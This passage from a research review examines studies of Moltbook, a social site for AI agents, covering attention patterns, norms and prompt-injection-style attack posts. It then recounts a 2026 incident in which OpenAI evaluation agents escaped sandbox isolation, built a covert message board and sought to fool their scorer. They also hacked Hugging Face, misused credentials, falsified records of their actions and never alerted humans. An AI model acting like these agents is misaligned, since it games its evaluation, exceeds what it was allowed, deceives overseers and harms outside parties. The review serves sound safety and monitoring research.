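| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January to 6 October | 4.19 million | 19.6 million | 184,909 | Not measured |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1.31 million | 6.7 million | About 121,000 | 3.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 1.04 million | 3.2 million | 148,335 | 2.9% |
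| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | 15,083 | 1.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | 27,269 | 4.1% |

Reciprocity is the share of directed ties that run both ways. If agent A comments on B's post, there is a tie from A to B, and it is reciprocal if B also comments on something by A.

The samples differ in size and coverage as well as length. Price and colleagues cover three more days than Zhang and colleagues but have about a seventh as many posts. They also collected no replies to comments, so their 1.0% is a lower bound. The busiest day is also uncertain. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 cryptocurrency posts on 9 February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues put the peak two or three days later, at 148,897 posts a day.

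De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. Most of the agents behind any February result had therefore left by the summer.

### Patterns that resemble human sites

Attention on Moltbook is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few posts receive a very large share of it. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia first removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. These were only 0.8% of posts but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all comments collected. Among the remaining posts, many still got little or no response, while a few had enormous discussions.

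Researchers often describe such a tail with a power law, in which the share of posts with at least x comments is proportional to x^(1 − α). The fitted α for posts with 100 or more comments was 2.22, so posts with at least 1,000 comments would be about 17 times rarer than posts with at least 100 (10^1.22 ≈ 17). On Reddit, where α is between 1.7 and 1.9, they would be five to eight times rarer. The power law is an approximation, and the lognormal, another heavy-tailed curve, fits the full eight months better.

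Upvotes were even more concentrated than posts. Price and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one member has everything. It was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The quarter of accounts that posted earliest averaged 1,692 upvotes each, while the quarter that posted latest averaged 1.9. Popular accounts may have become more popular because others saw them more often, but early accounts also had more time to collect votes and fewer competitors. The study cannot separate these causes.

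Interest in a post fades much as it does on Twitter. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia measured how much a post's total comments grow in each half-hour, and found that this growth rate falls with the post's age t roughly as t^(−1.23). A post whose total grows by 10% in half an hour when it is one hour old would grow by about 0.6% in half an hour when it is ten hours old. Posts from seven different months followed nearly the same curve, so the pattern continued after the launch.

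The clearest difference from human sites is in upvotes. On Reddit, average upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook they grow sublinearly, in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. If posts with 10 comments average 10 upvotes, the two relations give:

| Comments | Upvotes if proportional | Upvotes if sublinear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
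| 100 | 100 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 380 |

Ten times as many comments therefore bring only about six times as many upvotes. A general reluctance to vote would not explain this, because it would lower every number in the last column by the same proportion and leave the exponent at 1. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia also tested downvotes, the author's popularity, the timing of votes and contentious subjects, but none of these explained the pattern. Its cause is still unknown.

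### Rewards, norms and complaints

Feng and colleagues make the strongest case that the agents behaved socially. They report that agents responded to upvotes, developed local norms and objected when others broke them.

To study how upvotes affect posting, Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of its posts came afterwards. The share averaged about 60% among agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running popularity score, and about 35% among less popular agents. They conclude that upvotes encourage agents to post more.

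However, they did not compare these shares with what chance would produce. If an agent writes three posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, on average a third of its posts will come after the most popular one. For an agent with many posts, the expected share approaches half. The 35% may therefore show no effect. The 60% means popular agents tended to have their biggest success early, possibly because attention was easier to get then. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts receiving any comment dropped from 90% to 32% after 5 February, as the number of posts rose sharply.

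Feng and colleagues also report that rewards drew agents away from their stated interests. After their most upvoted post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less similar to their profiles than before. But similarity fell over time anyway, from 0.509 to 0.476 during the first week among agents that stayed active, so comparing posts before and after an arbitrary date might have shown a drop too. Profiles were a poor guide to what agents posted, since only 5.83% of posts passed a similarity threshold that 5% of randomly paired posts and profiles would pass.

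To look for norms, Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within 189 submolts and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear shared pattern. At least one group did in 130 of the submolts. This shows that formats recur, but agents running on the same model, or accounts belonging to one owner, could produce the same format without learning it from each other. Evidence that newcomers changed their style after joining would better support the existence of a norm.

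Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at subjects rather than formats and found that only 12 of the 863 submolts with enough posts to judge had a clear focus. Posts in the chess submolt, for example, covered many subjects but not chess.

The evidence of enforcement comes from an accidental experiment. Agents began creating units of a cryptocurrency called mbc-20 by publishing posts in a fixed computer-readable format. These posts eventually made up 57% of all posts in the data and appeared in 47 of 160 submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency. In the unrelated submolts, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the mbc-20 posts, of which 305 were complaints. Agents also complained in 30 submolts where no mbc-20 posts had appeared.

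The complaints are real reactions to other agents' behaviour, but "enforcement" is too strong a word for them. They made up about 0.03% of all posts, and Feng and colleagues do not show that the complaints stopped any agent. Agents also rarely used downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 on 6.7 million comments, and found no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

### How little the agents conversed

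All the estimates of reciprocity are low. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare theirs with 30 to 60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter, although the Twitter figure is for follows, which take less effort than comments.

In Zhang and colleagues' sample, 4.1% of ties ran both ways, about 200 times the roughly 0.02% expected if ties had formed at random. Although reciprocity was low, the agents did not pick their partners at random.

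Low reciprocity can result from a feed that shows everyone the same few authors, even if agents are willing to answer each other. Suppose 1,000 agents see posts by only 50 of them, and each agent comments on posts by ten of those authors. That makes 10,000 ties, but only the 500 ties among the authors can be reciprocated. Each of those has about a one in five chance of being reciprocated, so about 100 ties, or 1% of the total, are reciprocal.

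Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads were flat, meaning that no comment ever received a reply. That figure includes threads with a single comment, which are always flat. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments and found that 13.2% were flat. Large discussions usually had some replies to replies, but the longest chain typically had three levels, however many comments there were.

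In 91.4% of threads, the agent that wrote the post never commented. The first comment came after a median of 55 seconds. A classifier trained on human debates found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they answered. Greetings and questions can also lack such a connection, so this does not show that the agents ignored what they read.

Much of the text was repeated. In the first month, 30.4% of post titles were ones that appeared at least three times. Zhang and colleagues found one identical cryptocurrency message posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and saw signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every linked X account had claimed only one agent, and concluded that there were no coordinated groups with a single operator. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture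 and no description.

In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting (2026) argues that comparing agents' networks with human ones is not very useful, because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating. A low score on a human scale does not show whether the agents influenced one another. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with agents that had no contact.

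### Whether contact changed the agents

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* comes closest to such a comparison. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then tests two ways contact might change an agent.

In one test, the researchers checked whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts, and picked out the top and bottom 30% by score in each block. If agents learned from votes, their next block should be closer to the successful posts and further from the unsuccessful ones. For a baseline, they shuffled the scores within each block, which removes any link between a post's content and its success. The results with real and shuffled scores were almost identical.

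The other test measured whether an agent's writing became more similar to another agent's post after commenting on it. The researchers compared that post with the agent's own posts from before and after the comment. As a baseline, they did the same for posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Again there was no measurable difference. Agents also showed no general tendency to move towards the site's average content.

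These results undermine the claim that rewards changed what agents wrote about, but they do not rule out other kinds of influence. An agent may answer a comment thoughtfully without mentioning the subject in its next 20 posts. The agents with long enough histories for these tests were also unusually active, and many may have repeated a fixed script. A change in how an agent behaves outside Moltbook would not appear in its posts.

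The other studies have weaker comparisons:

- De Marzo, Marin and Garcia compare Moltbook with human sites and have no baseline without interaction.
- Price and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues describe the network without such a baseline.
- Feng and colleagues use shuffled data to check whether posts match profiles, but not to test the effect of rewards.
- Zerhoudi and colleagues compare behaviour before and after changes to Moltbook's instructions, which tests the influence of the platform rather than of other agents.

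Even the shuffled scores and uncommented posts come from agents that were already on the site. No study ran these agents alone, the way Zheng and colleagues ran their copies of one model.

### How both sets of findings can hold

A population can show regular patterns even if its members never change one another's minds. If a feed lists the newest posts first, and agents wake every half-hour and comment on whatever is at the top, each post will get many comments at first and fewer as newer posts push it down. Attention will decay smoothly even if no agent remembers or learns from anything it reads.

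Unequal activity can arise just as easily. If some owners set their agents to post all day and others lose interest after one post, the totals will be very uneven. Price and colleagues found that 46.3% of accounts acted exactly once. Unequal popularity also requires agents to respond to what others have made visible. If a busy discussion ranks higher in the feed, more agents see it and it becomes busier. Agents can thus direct one another's attention without changing one another's views.

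Evidence from another site suggests that this is enough. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that used a small public wiki to help one another with a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. A simple model in which agents copy whatever they see on the wiki reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of agents across pages.

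### Manipulative posts and the replies to them

Estimates of how much content was harmful depend heavily on how harm is defined. Zhang and colleagues searched for wording typical of attacks, such as attempts to make other agents follow hidden instructions or drop their safety rules, and found it in about 4% of posts and comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 17.3% as manipulative, 7.2% as malicious and 3.1% as toxic. Their broad manipulative category includes excessive flattery, appeals to fear and hostility to humans.

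The larger figures also rest on an indirect method. Two people labelled 44,376 posts, and a program then labelled about 2.5 million posts and comments by matching each one to the examples it most resembled. Posts can resemble each other in subject as well as intent, which may be why the program labelled 38% of content about agents' identity as manipulative. Even so, the harmful content was strikingly concentrated, with ten of about 30,500 authors producing a fifth of it.

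Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts had an average score six times that of other posts (309 compared with 51), and conclude that the platform amplified attack posts. But four posts, with scores between about 586,000 and 731,000, account for at least 56% of the attack posts' total score, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical attack post scored.

The vote counts are also doubtful. One agent publicly described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it. Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data cover the same days plus another month, found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook may have removed inflated votes or the posts that had them. Comment counts are probably a better measure of attention, and attack posts averaged 8.0 comments, compared with 3.8 for other posts.

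Other agents sometimes objected. Zhang and colleagues classified 7.5% of the replies to attack posts as defensive, such as warnings, and 4.9% as compliant. Another 17% discussed the post as a philosophical question, and most of the rest were neutral. The replies alone don't show whether an agent did what the post asked.

Manik and Wang found that 18.4% of posts urged other agents to do something, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Feng and colleagues report that the same study found these posts were more likely than others to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Many of the suggested actions may have been harmless, but this is some evidence that agents gave warnings where warnings were more relevant.

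### Applying the three tests of emergence

The best evidence on whether a human asked for a behaviour comes from Moltbook's instruction files, which agents fetched at every heartbeat and followed as a checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions and compared activity before and after each change. Some patterns had an obvious source in the files. The submolt m/general received 63.4% of posts, and every example of how to post used it. Until about 1 March, the checklist also had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts, which helps explain why agents were absent from the threads they started.

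Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow explicit steps and ignore general advice. The evidence for this is mixed. In the same update, Moltbook told agents to upvote everything they enjoyed, yet the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. The data end within days of the change, and no group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison.

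| Finding | Does it vanish without interaction? | Did a human ask for it? | Does it repeat training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, quickly fading attention | Partly: comments need posts, but the order of the feed may do the rest | Moltbook asked for comments, but nobody specified the pattern | Unlikely |
| Sublinear upvotes | Unknown | Unlikely, though the checklist left out upvoting at first | Unlikely, since Reddit differs |
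| More posting after upvotes | Effect not established | Unknown | Unknown |
| Recurring formats in submolts | Not shown | Sometimes, as with cryptocurrency posts | Probably in part |
| Complaints about mbc-20 posts | Yes, there would be nothing to complain about | Unknown | Probably in part, as people often complain about spam |
| Manipulative posts | Probably not, since one agent can write them alone | In some cases, probably | Probably in part |
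| Warnings under such posts | Yes | Partly: the files advised agents to correct wrong posts | Probably, including safety training |

The sublinear growth of upvotes is the most promising candidate for emergence. Nobody had an obvious reason to ask agents for it, and models could not have copied it from Reddit. It also lasted long after Moltbook added upvoting to the checklist. But it may come from a habit of individual agents, such as voting less often when a long discussion fills their context. Researchers could test this by showing single agents the same post with 10, 100 or 1,000 comments and recording how often they upvote it.

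## The message board built by OpenAI agents in July 2026

Over five days in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI ran a message board, shared files, gave one another tasks and made rules for resolving conflicts, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. Agents on Moltbook, by contrast, mostly commented on a post and moved on. The OpenAI group also got past its isolation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tampered with some records of its own actions.

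The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two researchers at METR, which tests AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote it using the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI limited their study to events up to 13 July and published its own account on 26 August, the same day the study came out.

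### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI gave every agent its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, and told it to use only the specified weakness. From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to find out what the models could do.

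Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified weakness cannot lead to the flag. Agents with an impossible task rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat. All the agents could reach an internal service for installing software, where they noticed traces of one another's activity. They could also create folders there and use the folder names, which other agents could see, to send short messages.

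At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Other agents found the request and replied through folder names too. PHASEONE10841 did not fully understand its role in starting the board, and wrote in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously. Another board had opened on the same service about five hours earlier, but it attracted much less traffic.

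The July board replaced one that OpenAI's agents had started in May. OpenAI first described the board publicly on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the speakers traced the breach to 7 May. In its later technical report, OpenAI dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a file asking others for a protein database it could not reach. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. OpenAI erased that board in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage, but the people leading the repair did not understand what the board was, and agents had a new one within days.

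### From a request for help to an attack

Three hours after the founder's request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The board grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents, not only because agents attracted one another. Only 23 new agents posted in the second three hours, and many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Most agents in the test never took part. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that took part would be 6% of them.

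Wijk and colleagues sorted about 70,000 messages by purpose. About 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, 10% reported results and 5% coordinated work. The rest were automatic logs. At least 24,778 messages, about 35%, were replies that named a sender or recipient. On Moltbook, by contrast, most threads had no replies to comments.

*Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a shortcut that produced the correct flag for any task. They had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also check how each agent got its flag, and would fail any agent that had used the shortcut. So rather than simply submit the flags, they spent the following days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

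The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking there for information about how the scorer operated. On 11 July, after an agent showed that one way of getting in worked, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. In all, about 700 agents took part.

The agents had all just received the same useful news, so a rise this steep could have happened without them copying one another for the sake of conformity. Wijk and colleagues analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that only 25 had a direct assignment or division of labour among their reasons for joining.

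### The conventions of the board

The first conventions appeared on the first evening. Agents took names, usually from their tasks, and labelled their messages with words such as ASK, ANSWER or IDEA. Many requests ended with a label for the reply to use, which made the reply easier to find. Messages also began with "zz", probably because the agents' usual tool for reading the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. The founder had used "zz" in its first request, and the others followed.

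On the morning of 9 July, agents began sharing files. Each entry could hold only a short text, so they split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and many wrote scripts to send and reassemble them. They had posted at least 5,161 files by the end of 13 July.

The main list soon grew very long, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, which were folders where others could leave them messages. An agent called AIC71C announced one on the evening of 9 July, but nobody posted in it. About five hours later, 23619E created its own. In its reasoning, it called this a new convention, which suggests it had not seen the earlier attempt.

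The idea spread slowly at first. A few minutes after creating its mailbox, 23619E tried to leave a message in a partner's mailbox, but the partner did not have one. The partner first used 23619E's mailbox about five hours later. About three hours after that, another agent opened a mailbox, and within about seven minutes yet another agent had inspected it and copied the format. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages using mailboxes.

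Agents on the board could study any public format and adopt it at once, unlike agents in the naming game, which could see only their own past meetings.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. They wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action. It is unclear when they began using these words, but AIC71C already used HOLD when announcing its mailbox.

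In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared, and the agent in charge of it was not responding. A teammate had a copy, but the team allowed only that agent to write the file. The teammate looked at how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The missing agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

Signed messages came last. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Anyone could post under any name, so agents began to use digital signatures. An agent published one key and kept secret a matching one, which was needed to produce its signatures. Anyone could then check the signatures with the published key.

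By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but not that this agent had a right to the name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signing still spread beyond the agents that introduced it, as agents that found the board after 13 July picked it up from the messages left there.

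### Dividing the work

An agent with the same task as the founder but a much larger budget arrived about ten hours after the board opened. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The newcomer appears in the published account as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI has removed part of its name.

This agent became an important coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those issued on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this one.

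Nobody had appointed PHASEONE[big], but it issued 10% of the assignments, and other agents issued the rest. It put some agents in charge of particular projects and had others recruit volunteers. Its large budget probably helped, because it could keep following a project after agents with less computing time had stopped.

Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face. One of them, JAN183411, became a coordinator soon after making a technical breakthrough. Others chose or received separate "lanes" of work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same division of labour, in which some agents looked for security flaws, some searched for passwords and other credentials, and some handled communication.

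At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. All eleven agents that the investigators rated as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by then or soon after. Activity fell sharply, but the effect of losing the coordinators is hard to separate from the effect of losing so many other members at the same time.

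### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments would probably end an agent's run or leave it unable to complete its task. Recruiters looked mainly for agents with little computing budget left and sometimes pressured them.

An agent called KAM1196A agreed to such an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, KAM1196A expressed reluctance to throw away its remaining budget, then decided to go ahead. The investigators are not certain that it did. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer promised to report back but never did, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

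Some of the agents that made these apparent sacrifices had less to lose than it seems. KAM1196A and several other volunteers had already seen flags obtained by the shortcut. They called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did, so they gave up little by ending their runs early.

An agent that thought it could still pass could be less willing to take risks. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment set one up for itself, then removed it minutes before submitting its answer. It had decided that the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its own result.

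Other cases are harder to explain by self-interest. Agents set up experiments whose results would arrive only after the agents themselves had stopped running, and some noted that only their peers would benefit. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run after others urged it to, though it too considered itself poisoned.

### Mistakes and refusals

The group was often badly coordinated. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Others overwrote work that another agent had asked them to leave alone. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. Another agent predicted a wave of system resets from very little evidence and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the resets did not come when it expected.

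The agents' most serious mistake was believing that the scorer checked how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores. The mistake was reasonable, because the published test did include the check. But agents helped spread it on the board by telling newcomers about the supposed check and warning them not to look at flags obtained by the shortcut.

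Very few agents refused to join the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but most continued. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

An agent could stop another by objecting publicly. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent named 38148C vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Yet an agent with the same name had found the credentials that made the attack possible.

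No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

These figures do not measure how often OpenAI's models would join any given attack. The investigators calculated the 90% participation rate from 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, and so had already joined a group largely devoted to cheating.

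### Why the agents cooperated

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
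| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents were looking for something that could help with their own task. An agent with an impossible task could gain little by working on it alone, but a general way to fool the scorer would help every agent, including the one that found it, so agents could cooperate without much concern for others.

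But self-interest does not explain all of the agents' behaviour. They often shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. The investigators also did not notice agents leaving the general work to others while concentrating on their own tasks.

OpenAI trains its models to work separately most of the time, but in some cases it lets them delegate work to other agents and talk to them. The company believes the unauthorised communication began when models carried this habit over to situations where it was not allowed. It says such communication then became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

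Agents could also mistake another agent's goals for their own. Messages from the board entered the same context as the original instructions, and agents did not always distrust these messages. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not authorise it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

### How much of it was emergent

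Many agents were already looking for shortcuts before they found the board, so their attempts to cheat did not depend on interaction. The conventions, assignments and joint experiments each needed other agents to read, copy or answer something. Wijk and colleagues think the group also reached technical milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but they ran no experiment to confirm this.

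No one at OpenAI asked the agents to build the message board. The company had tried to isolate them and had told them how to solve their tasks. But it had also trained some models to collaborate, which makes the behaviour less surprising.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that started the July board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier unintended board existed. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the agents invented the board in July. Training strengthens behaviour that leads to success, so the model may have learned to look for other agents. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing the model with one trained without a board. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

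The agents also had much in common from the start. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. They faced similar problems too. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Copies of one model stuck at the same dead end are likely to look for help in the same places. The shared model may also explain why agents understood one another's very terse messages and why two of them separately came up with mailboxes. To that extent, they resemble the identical forecasters in the prediction market, which did not need to interact to make the same mistakes.

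Shared training is a much weaker explanation for why one copy became a coordinator and another a volunteer, or why agents ignored AIC71C's mailbox but copied a later one. These outcomes depended on the agents' budgets, when they arrived and which messages they saw. Labels, mailboxes and digital signatures are familiar from human computing, so the models did not have to invent them. The emergent part is how the group adopted them. For example, it turned to signatures after a case of mistaken identity.

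### Competing views of the danger

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which she imagines beginning inside an AI company. Her starting point was the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents changed tests or looked up answers. Her reasons for this judgment include the number of agents, their cooperation, their attempts to alter records, and projects that continued after individual agents had stopped.

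Cotra also expects that within about six months, advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. She thinks such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Her forecast is about what agents will be able to do, and she does not predict a takeover in that time.

A more modest reading is that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test. Communication, theft and altered records all helped with that, and none of them requires a lasting wish for power. The evidence on deception fits this reading fairly well. The agents often planned to mislead the scorer or get around automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of planning to deceive people. "More than halfway" is also a personal judgement, since nobody has a scale for distance to a takeover.

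The design of ExploitGym cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because the agents that left notes in May were looking for missing files in ordinary training tasks. Some critics blame the test, which asked agents to hack, gave many of them impossible tasks, and seemed to indicate that they would fail if they used another method. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

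OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". It reports that after the period Wijk and colleagues studied, agents turned back to the company's own network and had gained full administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. The independent investigators did not examine that activity, so their findings cannot show whether the agents' aims had changed by then.

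## Monitoring: what it took to investigate the message board

OpenAI staff saw signs of unauthorised communication weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The outage that led OpenAI to rebuild its package service in July was the third such sign, according to the company's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the first board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
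| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the service as a message board, and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought the service down, and an alert followed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, and on 6 July switched to a new, empty copy of the service |
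| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack |

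OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and by 17:00 UTC the next day agents were communicating again. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had attacked it when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

Most of OpenAI's warnings came from security tools and a failing service, not from anyone reading the agents' messages. Better detection would not have been enough, because on 27 June the staff already understood much of what was happening and still judged that the run could continue.

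OpenAI has since changed that default. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The July board received about 260 messages in that time on average, and a person who spends 30 seconds on each can read only 60.

OpenAI also had programs to check the reasoning that agents write down as they work, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

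### Three visits to OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days at the company and ended up spending six, over three visits, because each visit showed them how much was missing. Wijk and colleagues describe what they had each time:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the agents' board activity covered |
|---|---|---|
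| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, later about 285 | Not yet known |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This suited a study of the break-in but left out agents that contributed to the group's other projects. The investigators needed the larger set to trace most messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and to work out how the joint projects had developed. During the third visit, they also learned that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, and every case they found was a small test.

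To check how complete the final set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six. Since only one author was missing, they concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't quite support "well over", because one miss is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%.

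The investigators also saw none of the board's messages from before the switch on 6 July. OpenAI copied the July board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. The investigators think significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

The transcripts did not record when each action happened, which made it hard to tell which agent had copied which. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, half the estimates were within 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

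The investigators took no payment, although OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### How long it would take to read everything

The service's store held about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million were board entries, most of them fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 individual messages among the rest, although their count by category comes to about 70,000. Reading 63,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take one person 525 hours, or about 13 working weeks.

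That is too much for three people with six days, but a large company could manage it. Five readers on duty at all hours could have kept up with the board's average traffic, but they would have had trouble understanding it. The message that started the board contained the name of a task, the words "no consumer", and a request for an idea. A reader would have needed the transcript of the agent that posted it to learn that the agent considered its task impossible.

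The transcripts are much longer. Their length is measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, and many ran to several million. Suppose the average was 2 million, that a token is about three quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Then:

- 1,300 transcripts × 2 million tokens = 2.6 billion tokens
- 2.6 billion tokens × 0.75 = 1.95 billion words
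- 1.95 billion words ÷ 250 = 7.8 million minutes, or 130,000 hours
- 130,000 hours ÷ 2,000 = 65 years of work for one person

The average length is a guess, and code takes longer to read than prose, so the true figure could easily be higher. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours, enough to read about one six-hundredth of the total.

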